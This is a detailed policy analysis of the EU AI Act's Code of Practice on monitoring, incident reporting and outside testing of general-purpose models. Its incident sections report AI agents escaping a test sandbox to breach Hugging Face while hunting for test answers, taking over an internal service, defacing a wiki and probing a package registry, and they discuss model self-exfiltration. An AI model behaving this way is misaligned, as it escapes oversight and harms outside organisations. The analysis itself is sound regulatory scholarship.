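*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that monitoring a released model reaches into the products built on it, creates "significant privacy challenges" and can conflict with rules that bind highly regulated customers around the world. It proposes a lighter duty, under which the model provider would investigate reports from companies that build or use products and act on them as appropriate. A later industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, does not repeat the privacy argument and concentrates on overlap with the rest of the Act. It calls for a range of techniques for companies to consider, none of them compulsory where other parts of the Act already apply.

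The overlap is smaller than this argument implies. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and most chatbots and coding assistants are not high-risk. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human supervision, are not necessarily high-risk either. For products that are not high-risk, Measure 3.5 duplicates nothing in Article 72. Even for high-risk products there is no overlap yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the relevant rules.

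Some overlap will remain. A company that sells a CV filter built on its own model will have to check the filter against the requirements for high-risk systems, and the model against its own estimate of systemic risk, using much of the same evidence. The burden should be manageable, because the AI Office oversees AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains. The Office could accept one set of records for both purposes, although nothing in the Code obliges it to.

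Privacy is a more serious objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and upload confidential contracts, and a company that examines conversations for signs of weapons research will also come across these. The legislators recognised a version of this problem in Recital 155, under which monitoring of high-risk systems should not cover sensitive operational data of law-enforcement authorities. The Code has no equivalent exception, but its drafters made the logging of inputs and outputs optional and specified "privacy-preserving" techniques for it. Data-protection law also remains fully in force under the Code.

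A bank or a hospital may be unable to let an American supplier read its data, whatever the supplier has promised the AI Office. The final text of Measure 3.5 doesn't force the supplier to choose between its promises and such customers, because the firm requirement covers only systems that the supplier itself provides or deploys. The supplier could monitor its own chatbot closely and agree with the bank that the bank will report problems. The conflict would return if the bank bought the supplier's own product, such as a business version of the chatbot. The supplier would then need a way to monitor the model without reading the bank's documents.

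A model provider also often knows little about what other companies do with its model. Article 53 requires it to give information to companies that build on the model, but does not require those companies to give information back. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps between what model providers, product companies and users know. This is a good reason not to hold a provider responsible for everything that happens in its customers' products. It is also a reason to have the provider monitor the use it can see, since no single customer can see how the model is used across all products.

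### Would acting on reports be enough?

The proposal to rely on customer reports is inexpensive, respects confidentiality, and gets descriptions of problems from the people closest to them. It might work well for a fault such as a model giving dangerous medical advice in a hospital's software, because the hospital has a strong reason to report it.

Monitoring after release would work badly for three of the four specified risks. A criminal who uses a model to write malware won't report it, and the company whose product the criminal uses may never notice. Someone who seeks help with a biological weapon won't report it either. Victims of manipulation often never use the product and don't know that a model wrote what they read. An attacker can also spread the work over several products so that each company sees only a harmless part.

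Any sensible arrangement would still include reports, and the Code lists several kinds among its methods. Mätzler writes that the AI Office has opened its own reporting channel for companies that build on models, along with a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. A model provider that only waited for reports might therefore learn of a problem from the regulator.

A provider outside the Code could still argue that handling reports satisfies Article 55, since the article prescribes no method. Whether that argument succeeds should depend on the risk. For loss of control, the provider might be able to defend a combination of reports and repeated testing. For cyber offence, it would struggle to explain how it had assessed a risk that arises from use if it relied on misusers or their victims to come forward.

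### What the drafters conceded

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* describes two provisions in Measure II.4.14, the draft's monitoring measure. The draft already encouraged companies to consider several techniques, and it obliged them to monitor products built on the model, either to detect breaches of use restrictions or as part of the provider's own systems. The final text treats these provisions differently.

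| Subject | Earlier drafts, as the industry papers describe them | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of use restrictions | Monitoring required (third draft) | One of eleven example methods |
| The provider's own products | Monitoring required (third draft) | Still required |
| Regular review of the company's safety framework | Reports on adherence and adequacy every six months (second draft) | Assessment at least every 12 months, sooner if there are grounds for doubt |
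| Updates to the Model Report | Industry wanted them only after major shifts in a model's risk profile | After material changes, plus every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

The concession on use restrictions matters most for customers' products. A provider's terms of use bind everyone who builds on its model, so a requirement to detect breaches could have meant monitoring them all. Signatories now only have to consider detecting breaches. They do have to monitor their own products, but the objection to that was always weaker, because a company that runs a chatbot already has access to it and decides how it works.

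The changes to reporting address much of the complaint that regular reports are "not risk-based" and take engineers away from safety work, because a model that hasn't changed needs no six-monthly update. The industry did not get everything it asked for, since a company must still report on a changed model even if it believes the change made no difference to the risk, unless another exception applies. That seems to me a reasonable check on the company's judgement, though it will sometimes produce unnecessary paperwork.

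According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, a group of members of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss, complained that the Code narrowed the scope of the Act. They also objected that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on significant changes to it. They were complaining about the Code in general, and the changes to monitoring are small compared with, for example, the removal of discrimination from the compulsory risks.

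### Why a test before release goes out of date

Defenders of monitoring argue that a model's abilities change after the company has tested it. Further training can add skills. Given tools, a model that could only describe how to break into a computer can attempt it. More computing power at run time also helps, because a model will solve some problems in an hour that it can't solve in ten seconds. A company can quickly raise the time limit without altering the model. A test result therefore applies only to the model with particular tools and a particular amount of time, and both may change later.

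This argument is correct, but it supports the rules on updating reports better than monitoring. The company usually makes these changes itself, so it can test the model again before customers get the new version. Measure 7.6 already requires this. Monitoring is necessary for changes the company doesn't control. Customers connect the model to software the testers never saw, users share ways of getting round its safeguards, and outsiders work out how to get more from it than the company did. If anyone can download the model, other people can also train it further.

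Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic told its model Claude to run a small office vending business at a profit, choosing the stock and setting prices. Claude did well at first, finding suppliers of unusual drinks that employees wanted, but by the end of the month the business had lost money. Claude had sold metal cubes below cost and given large discounts to employees who asked. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team.

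Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then ran at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The test in Anthropic's offices, among people who knew the project, was a poor predictor of how the agent would behave among journalists.

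The experiment shows that a change of users alone can alter an agent's behaviour, and that some failures appear only after weeks of operation. Both are hard to reproduce in a short test before release. However, the experiment involved one business and trivial sums, and its losses on snacks were not a systemic risk. It also doesn't show that abilities grow after release, since the system at the newspaper was the same one that had done well before.

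The security incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 are weaker evidence for monitoring released models than they seem. Euractiv links the Commission's first information requests to a series of widely reported cyber incidents at several large laboratories. But in the break-in at Hugging Face, the model with the broadest confirmed role was an internal OpenAI research model, which monitoring of released models would not have covered. The incident is a better argument for monitoring models inside the company, which Measure 3.5 doesn't require until a model is on the market.

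Gardhouse and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion than the Code's drafters. They argue that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that this is a poor assumption for agents that act and adapt on their own. They also doubt that intermittent oversight gives regulators the tools to supervise agents and intervene when necessary. On this view, a report every six months is too slow, and waiting for customers' complaints, as the industry proposes, would be even slower.

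CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, assessed the Code more favourably soon after it appeared. It described monitoring as part of continuous risk management, together with light tests and incident tracking, and judged that the safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". That judgement does not show that the Code goes beyond the law, because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation rather than average practice, but industry could still cite it in its own favour.

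### How the AI Office reads Measure 3.5

The signatories and the regulator have a joint forum, the Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office chairs it, and its purpose is "to facilitate a coherent application of the Code", according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how companies can draw on information about real-world use in their monitoring.

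Accounts of that meeting differ in tone. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) says that analysing how people use a model "can support" monitoring, contribute to risk assessment and complement tests before release. CADE's shorter summary, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, is just as cautious. The German publication Digital Magazin (2026) links the presentation to Measure 3.5 and dates the Commission's report on the meeting to 3 August. It adds that providers *must* now observe how people use their models, and that those who file only one-off safety reports will have to rebuild their processes completely.

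CADE's version fits the Code better. Signatories had already committed to monitoring in July 2025, so the meeting did not replace a one-off test with continuous observation. Usage analysis is one of the eleven example methods, and the AI Office seems to have recommended it without making it compulsory. Digital Magazin also wrongly suggests that unexpected patterns of use could move a provider into a different risk category. Monitoring can show that a risk has become unacceptable or that a report needs updating, but classification under Article 51 is a separate decision, although the Commission may consider the number of users when it designates a model.

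The presentation still matters, because signatories agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. Remarks at a meeting probably don't count as such guidance. But a company that hears its regulator recommend a method will find it harder to explain later why it didn't use it, so an optional example could gradually become an expected practice.

Five weeks after the meeting, the Commission asked companies how they monitor the use of released models, as part of its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, a request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, and concerns what is necessary to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The question about monitoring is therefore the best available sign that the Commission sees some monitoring as part of the legal duty in Article 55, not only as a promise made in the Code,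 but it doesn't show how much monitoring the duty requires. A company that refused to analyse conversations on privacy grounds, and relied instead on public sources, customer reports and repeated testing, would still have a respectable case that it complies.

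## Reporting incidents and near misses

Unlike monitoring after release, reporting serious incidents is an explicit duty under Article 55(1)(c), and it binds Meta as much as any signatory of the Code. The article requires companies to report "without undue delay" but does not specify how many days they have or how sure they must be that their model was involved. The Code's Commitment 9 specifies both and adds to the events a company must report.

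### Which harms count

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that these terms are vague. This definition covers AI systems, while Article 55 binds model providers, but Recital 115 largely closes that gap. Under the recital, a provider must report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 115*). A company therefore can't escape the duty by arguing that its model was only one component of someone else's product, and an accident during development can also count.

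Measure 9.3 of the Code covers all four kinds of harm and adds a fifth, a "serious cybersecurity breach". Such breaches include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Self-exfiltration means the model copies itself out of secure storage.

| Harm | In Article 3(49)? | First report due under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
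| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of a model | No | 5 days |
| Death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights rules | Yes | 15 days |

Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server and its developer deletes the copy the next day. Nobody is hurt and no infrastructure fails. The Code requires a report, but the Act probably doesn't. A lawyer might argue that the copying is serious harm to property because the weights are worth a great deal, but the company still has its model.

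Recital 115 does not support adding leaks and model theft to the events that a provider must report. It mentions them only in its sentences on cybersecurity, which correspond to the separate duty in Article 55(1)(d). The best argument for including them is that whoever steals a model can remove its safeguards, and the AI Office can do little if it hears of the theft only after someone has used the model to cause harm.

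Signatories could use the Code's glossary to argue against the wider list. Where the Safety and Security chapter uses a term that Article 3 of the Act defines, the Act's definition prevails. "Serious incident" is such a term, and Commitment 9 concerns only serious incidents. A signatory could therefore claim that Measure 9.3 only sets deadlines, and that signatories must report a breach only if it also causes one of the Act's four harms. The breach clause would then cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to five for, say, a cyberattack that seriously damages property, but the Code would add no new category of incident. The argument is reasonable, but it would leave most cases of self-exfiltration unreported, which the drafters can hardly have intended, since they named it. Signatories have also agreed to read the chapter in light of its purpose.

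### Suspected causes and deadlines

A signatory must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. Article 55 contains no such phrase, but Article 73, which covers incidents with high-risk systems, requires a provider to report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link" (reproduced in Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, 2024).

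Critics could object, as they do about monitoring, that the legislators wrote this rule for high-risk systems and left it out of the chapter on models. The objection is weaker here because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". Finding out why a model did something can take months, and a company that waited for proof would have trouble justifying the delay. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers only high-risk systems, so it does not settle the point. The Commission has a separate reporting template for models with systemic risk, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

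The drafters seem to have taken most of the deadlines from Article 73 as well, which allows two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other harms. Only the five-day limit is new. The Code is more lenient about when the deadlines start. Article 73 counts from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and the Code from when the company becomes aware that its *model was involved*. If a developer read about a power cut in the newspaper and learned a month later that its model had helped to cause it, its two days would begin only when it learned of the model's role.

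The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that it was involved, the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can say if it doesn't yet know something. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

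An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The company thus largely decides when the 60 days begin. But it gains little by stalling, because it must send updates every four weeks until then. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers less reluctant to send one.

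### What happened to near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Measure II.12.2 of the third draft would have required companies to track, document and report near misses. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to make any such reporting voluntary, arguing that the scope was unclear and that the Act "only scopes in confirmed incidents".

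Microsoft was right that near misses fall outside Article 3(49), which covers only incidents that lead to harm. But the definition doesn't include the word "confirmed", and a harm that has occurred is a serious incident even while engineers are still working out its cause.

The drafters gave way on reporting. In the final text by Samwald and colleagues, near misses appear in four measures:

- Under Measure 1.3, a company must reassess its safety framework if a near miss suggests that the risks from one of its models are not acceptable.
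- Under Measure 2.1, it must take near misses into account when it compiles its list of possible systemic risks.
- Under Measure 7.6, a near miss can oblige it to update its Model Report.
- Under Measure 9.2, its report on a serious incident must include related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

A company does not have to file an incident report for a near miss alone, and Measure 9.3 sets no deadline for reporting one. The AI Office might still learn of it through an updated Model Report, but only if the company decides that the event materially undermined its case for the model's safety.

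The final Code mostly keeps the draft's tracking of near misses, although it never requires tracking outright. Measure 2.1 refers to information about near misses "pursuant to Commitment 9", but Commitment 9 now requires such information only in connection with a serious incident. The reference looks like a leftover from the draft. Even so, a company can't comply with Measures 1.3, 2.1 and 7.6 without keeping a record of near misses.

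### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, when agents escaped their test environment. OpenAI (2026) explained that they were looking for the answers to the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on the unreleased research prototype, with some safeguards switched off for the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the damage as it appeared on 16 July. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside specialists and informed the police, but had not yet established whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI's later technical report adds that the agents downloaded four private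 code repositories.

Whether this meets Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident is debatable. An agent with tools is an AI system, as the definition requires. No deaths or injuries have been reported, and even if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure, the disruption was not irreversible. The incident could still qualify in two ways. The agents used login credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users, and unauthorised access to personal data could breach data-protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. The copied code and the cost of rebuilding could also amount to serious harm to property, but the Act does not define "serious".

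The intrusion easily fits the Code's wording because it was a cyberattack that breached another company's security. On the narrow reading of the glossary, though, OpenAI could have argued that it owed no report unless one of the Act's harms had occurred. In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act itself, but warn that future incidents may not be.

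A second legal obstacle was that the prototype was never on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. OpenAI's argument for silence is weaker because the prototype did not act alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have been on the market already. Recital 115 also weakens it, because it covers incidents caused by a model's *development*.

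OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. It noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, and on 20 July it concluded that this was probably connected to the break-in. Counting from 20 July, the Code's deadlines would have been:

- 25 July for the first report, if the intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 4 August, if it counted only as harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights rules;
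- 22 August for the first update, if OpenAI had filed on 25 July and the incident was still unresolved.

The choice between the first two dates mattered because the Commission could not issue fines until 2 August.

OpenAI seems to have acted well within either limit. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so it must have told the Commission within about a day of making the connection. The date of its formal report is less clear. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed in September that the report had arrived but would not say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

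None of this was public at the time. In Soares' article of 30 July, an association of small technology companies complained that Europe had responded to the first autonomous intrusion on record with "silence".

### Learning of incidents late

OpenAI reported quickly once it knew its models were responsible, but it found out late. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent five days before OpenAI identified its models as the source. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review media reports and similar sources for signs of incidents. But the Code's reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware, so each day that OpenAI failed to make the connection delayed its deadline.

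OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted it to unusual activity. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the compromise of Hugging Face began. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

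The discovery of 5 July looks like a near miss in the Code's sense. OpenAI might have had to report it under the third draft, but the final text required the company to mention it only afterwards, as part of the chain of events that led to the intrusion. The discovery is the best evidence for the draft provision, which Microsoft opposed, but an early report might not have prevented anything. The AI Office would have had less than a week to act, and OpenAI says its own incident leaders had not grasped the significance of what the agents were doing. Compulsory reporting might have helped more by forcing someone senior at OpenAI to look into the discovery.

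Other cases took even longer to emerge. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing about 140,000 past test runs, Stegmüller writes in *Hugging-Face-Hack*. It could do so only because it had kept the records. That supports the Code's reasoning that companies must collect information before an incident, since the information may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice one.

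Outsiders discovered two more OpenAI cases. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents turned a German wiki for software developers into their own message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages, which they attributed to 3,103 agents. In some cases the agents tried to exploit security flaws in the site. In September, independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. They alleged that the agents had looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

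OpenAI filed an incident report on neither case, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article infers that the company may be applying a fairly narrow reading of "serious incident". (ABC Color's headline links the report that Regnier confirmed to the wiki, but he was probably referring to the one on Hugging Face.)

Even without a narrow reading, OpenAI could have kept quiet about RubyGems without breaking the Code, unless the agents succeeded. If OpenAI's account is correct, there was nothing to report. If the researchers are right but the attempt failed, it was a near miss, which the final Code does not require companies to report. The rule on suspected causes wouldn't require a report either, because it covers doubt about whether the model caused a harm, not whether any harm occurred.

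The wiki is a harder case because no single edit did much damage. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one event, when serious harm may build up from many interactions. Part of their concern is that nobody can tell who is responsible, which doesn't apply when all the agents come from one company. But cumulative harm is still a problem for Article 3(49), since thousands of trivial intrusions may never amount to "serious" harm to property.

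The people best placed to notice such cases, like the owner of a wiki overrun by agents, can't easily use any of the AI Office's three reporting channels. The general complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties, according to Help Net Security. The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to the company, and the third channel is for firms that build products on the company's model. Signatories have to tell outsiders about any direct reporting channels, but this helps the wiki's owner only if they know whose agents are involved.

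### The Commission's questions

Stegmüller, citing Euronews, writes that by mid-October the Commission had found the companies' voluntary answers insufficient. The AI Office then demanded detailed information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents during their tests. Constantin's article calls this an investigation, but the known steps are requests for information.

The Commission asked both companies more questions in November. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which matters for reporting because a company that can't follow what its agents are doing will learn of incidents even later.

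The question about numbers suggests that the Commission does not assume it has received a report on every relevant event. In an open letter to EU leaders the same month, The Future Society and two other organisations argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Incident reporting clearly has this problem, since the company decides whether an event was serious, whether its model was involved and when it became aware of this.

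The Commission's power to request information makes up for part of what the final Code left out. How a company handles near misses is relevant to whether it has assessed its risks properly, so the Commission can ask about near misses that companies don't have to report. But it has to know enough to ask, and independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the wiki and RubyGems cases.

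## Testing by outside evaluators

The Code requires signatories to have independent evaluators test a model before release and to give such evaluators free access to it afterwards. Industry groups treat this as the clearest case of the drafters overruling the legislators. In December 2024, CCIA Europe listed mandatory third-party assessment among the ideas that legislators had "explicitly rejected" when negotiating the Act. DOT Europe, a lobby group for internet companies, made a more cautious claim about the third draft. Its policy director, Elias Papadopoulos, said compulsory third-party assessment before and after release was "not an obligation in the AI Act itself", according to Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*.

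DOT Europe is right about the text, since Article 55(1)(a) does not specify who should evaluate a model. CCIA Europe's claim is about the negotiations, so whether it is accurate depends on the drafts.

### What the negotiators dropped

Outside testing was under discussion by April 2023. An interim draft for the European Parliament, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), would have required every provider of a "foundational model", an early term for a general-purpose model, to reduce risks and evaluate its models "with the involvement of independent experts". Parliament adopted its formal position in June.

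In October 2023, the Spanish government, which was chairing the Council, proposed stricter rules for "very capable" models only, including red-teaming (adversarial testing) by vetted outside testers. This account comes from *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a critical statement by the European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, which the German developer Aleph Alpha co-signed. The association found the process insufficiently clear but did not oppose outside testing. It proposed regular tests by outsiders vetted by the AI Office before a model's release, and checks by independent auditors afterwards. Companies that published their models and risk documentation would have been exempt, so the burden would have fallen on closed competitors. The industry clearly wasn't united against outside testing, though the exemption may explain some of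 the association's support.

After the talks of 24 October, the tiered approach seemed close to agreement and Parliament gave up its plan for rules covering all foundation models, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The requirement for outside testers then began to weaken. On 7 November, Spain proposed making them optional, with adversarial evaluations by "internal or qualified external red teams", according to the law firm Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Akin describes the Commission as having to use these evaluations, so it is unclear who would have had the duty.

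France, Germany and Italy opposed the tiered approach altogether, and negotiators made no progress at a meeting on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The next day, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), Spain circulated a compromise with what it called "only very limited obligations". The compromise still required providers to evaluate their models, but its articles did not require adversarial testing or mention outsiders. It left the detailed measures for managing systemic risk to codes of practice.

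By 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had restored adversarial testing as a duty for models with systemic risk, but it did not bring back outside testers. Legal scholar Philipp Hacker's (2023) summary of the final deal also lists model evaluation and documented adversarial testing, without specifying who should carry them out.

The drafting history is the best evidence for CCIA Europe. The negotiators had considered outside testing, but they did not make it compulsory when they put adversarial testing back into the text. Still, "explicitly rejected" is too strong. The drafts show that a requirement for outside testing was narrowed and then dropped while governments were arguing over whether to have any binding rules for large models. They contain no decision specifically against outside testers. Since the same drafts introduced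 codes of practice, the negotiators may also have meant to leave the question to a code.

The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model if the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. An industry lawyer could argue that the legislators therefore saw outside testing as a power for the regulator to use when needed, not as a routine step before every release.

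### Internal or external, "as appropriate"

Under Recital 114, providers should perform the necessary evaluations, particularly before they first place a model on the market. These include adversarial testing, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". This wording is probably deliberate because, according to the Council of the EU, negotiators spent January 2024 aligning the recitals with the agreed articles.

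Microsoft's paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, concludes that providers may choose either internal or outside testing. The Code's drafters took "as appropriate" to mean that outside testing is appropriate in some cases, and tried to define those cases. The recital is compatible with both readings because it doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate.

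The recital can't make outside testing compulsory, since a recital creates no duty. It could still influence how a court reads Article 55's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluation. Some tests for nuclear risk, for example, need secret information that a company's own staff may not be allowed to see. The Commission could reasonably argue that internal testing alone is inadequate there, even for a company that never signed the Code. Its argument would be much weaker where the company employs leading experts on the risk in question.

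### From the second draft to the final Code

Some respondents to the first draft wanted stricter rules on outside assessment, while others wanted it to be voluntary. Providers pointed to the shortage of assessors and feared that compulsory assessment would turn into a system of official approval before release. The second draft therefore required outside assessment before release only in certain cases, and left providers free to disagree with the results. Few respondents had objected to outside assessment after release.

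The third draft kept both requirements, but neither side was satisfied. CCIA Europe complained to Euronews of "burdensome external risk assessments". In Germany, Küsters argued in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the drafters had "severely restricted" external audits. He thought this favoured dominant companies, which can more easily audit themselves.

Microsoft asked the drafters to encourage outside assessment instead of requiring it, and only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors. Microsoft wanted all three conditions to be met, whereas either of the first two had been enough in the second draft. Under Microsoft's version, a large company with a good safety team would never even have been encouraged to seek outside assessment.

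The drafters did not accept this.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When outsiders must test before release | If the company can't show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise to assess it | For each systemic risk, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" or the company can't find an evaluator |
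| If the company finds no evaluator | Rely on internal tests and justify this in the Model Report | Take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable |
| Access after release | Within 30 days of a formal request, as a performance indicator | "Adequate" access, with no deadline |
| Publication of findings | After 60 days' notice, as a performance indicator | Company can delay it by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |

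### Before release

Appendix 3.5 of the final Code requires outside evaluations in addition to the signatory's own. Under Samwald and colleagues' glossary, an "independent external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and must reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The definition doesn't expressly exclude paid work, so a laboratory that earns a small part of its income from the signatory could probably still qualify, but one that depends on a single contract with it for its income could not.

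Evaluators also need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. If they need confidential information, they must agree to protect it. The company gives them adequate access, information, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal workings and a version with few or no safeguards. The company can't store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission.

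Under one of two exceptions, a company can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, or only negligibly higher. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk. It has to know the reference model in detail, so it will usually choose one of its own.

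A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model should often qualify for this exception, but a company's strongest new model usually won't, at least for risks that grow with ability. One weakness is that the exception doesn't require outsiders to have tested the reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

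The other exception applies if the company looks early for a qualified evaluator and still fails to appoint one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of sufficient effort. The company can then release the model, but must consider the uncertainty caused by the missing evaluation.

The evaluators cannot veto a release. The company makes that decision and describes in its Model Report whether and how their input informed it. It also attaches any available reports from the evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality. The AI Office therefore receives evidence that the company did not write, but the release does not need the Office's approval. This should address most of the concern that outside testing would become an official approval requirement in practice.

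### Free access after release

The rules on access after release are in Measure 3.5, alongside the other monitoring methods, and are more unusual. For each systemic risk, a signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators adequate free access to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market;
- that version's chains of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chains of thought, if available.

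The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. A company may, as appropriate, offer access over the internet, on its premises or on hardware it supplies, or publish the model's weights. It must also publish its criteria for selecting evaluators.

The version with the fewest safeguards is often a "helpful-only" model, which the company has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model could explain it without that safeguard. This matters because users keep finding ways around refusals.

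Outside researchers also risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats if they publish embarrassing results. Measure 3.5 forbids legal or technical retaliation against evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. To keep this protection, they must not intentionally:

- disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- misuse confidential user data in violation of EU law;
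- use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety;
- use their findings to threaten anyone.

They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless the case is exceptional, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. That exception could be too broad, since almost any new way around a model's safeguards becomes more dangerous once it is public. The Code doesn't specify who decides whether a case is exceptional.

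### The practical objections

Microsoft argues in its paper that few outside experts can assess these risks, and that the science of testing models is young. There is no agreed way to judge whether an outsider's test is valid. Making such tests compulsory would therefore use up scarce staff without a clear benefit.

The Code addresses the shortage by making an exception for companies that can't find an evaluator, but this creates a loophole. A company could run a formal search, offer evaluators unattractive terms, and then proceed without one. How much that matters depends on whether the AI Office checks that the company allowed for the additional uncertainty, for instance by leaving a wider safety margin.

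The lack of testing standards is a weaker objection to outside evaluation because it applies equally to the company's own tests. If nobody can tell a good test from a bad one, there is little reason to trust the results of a company that wants to sell the model. Two teams using different methods are more likely to notice a mistake than one team. Poor outside evaluators could still do harm by making a weak internal assessment look independently supported.

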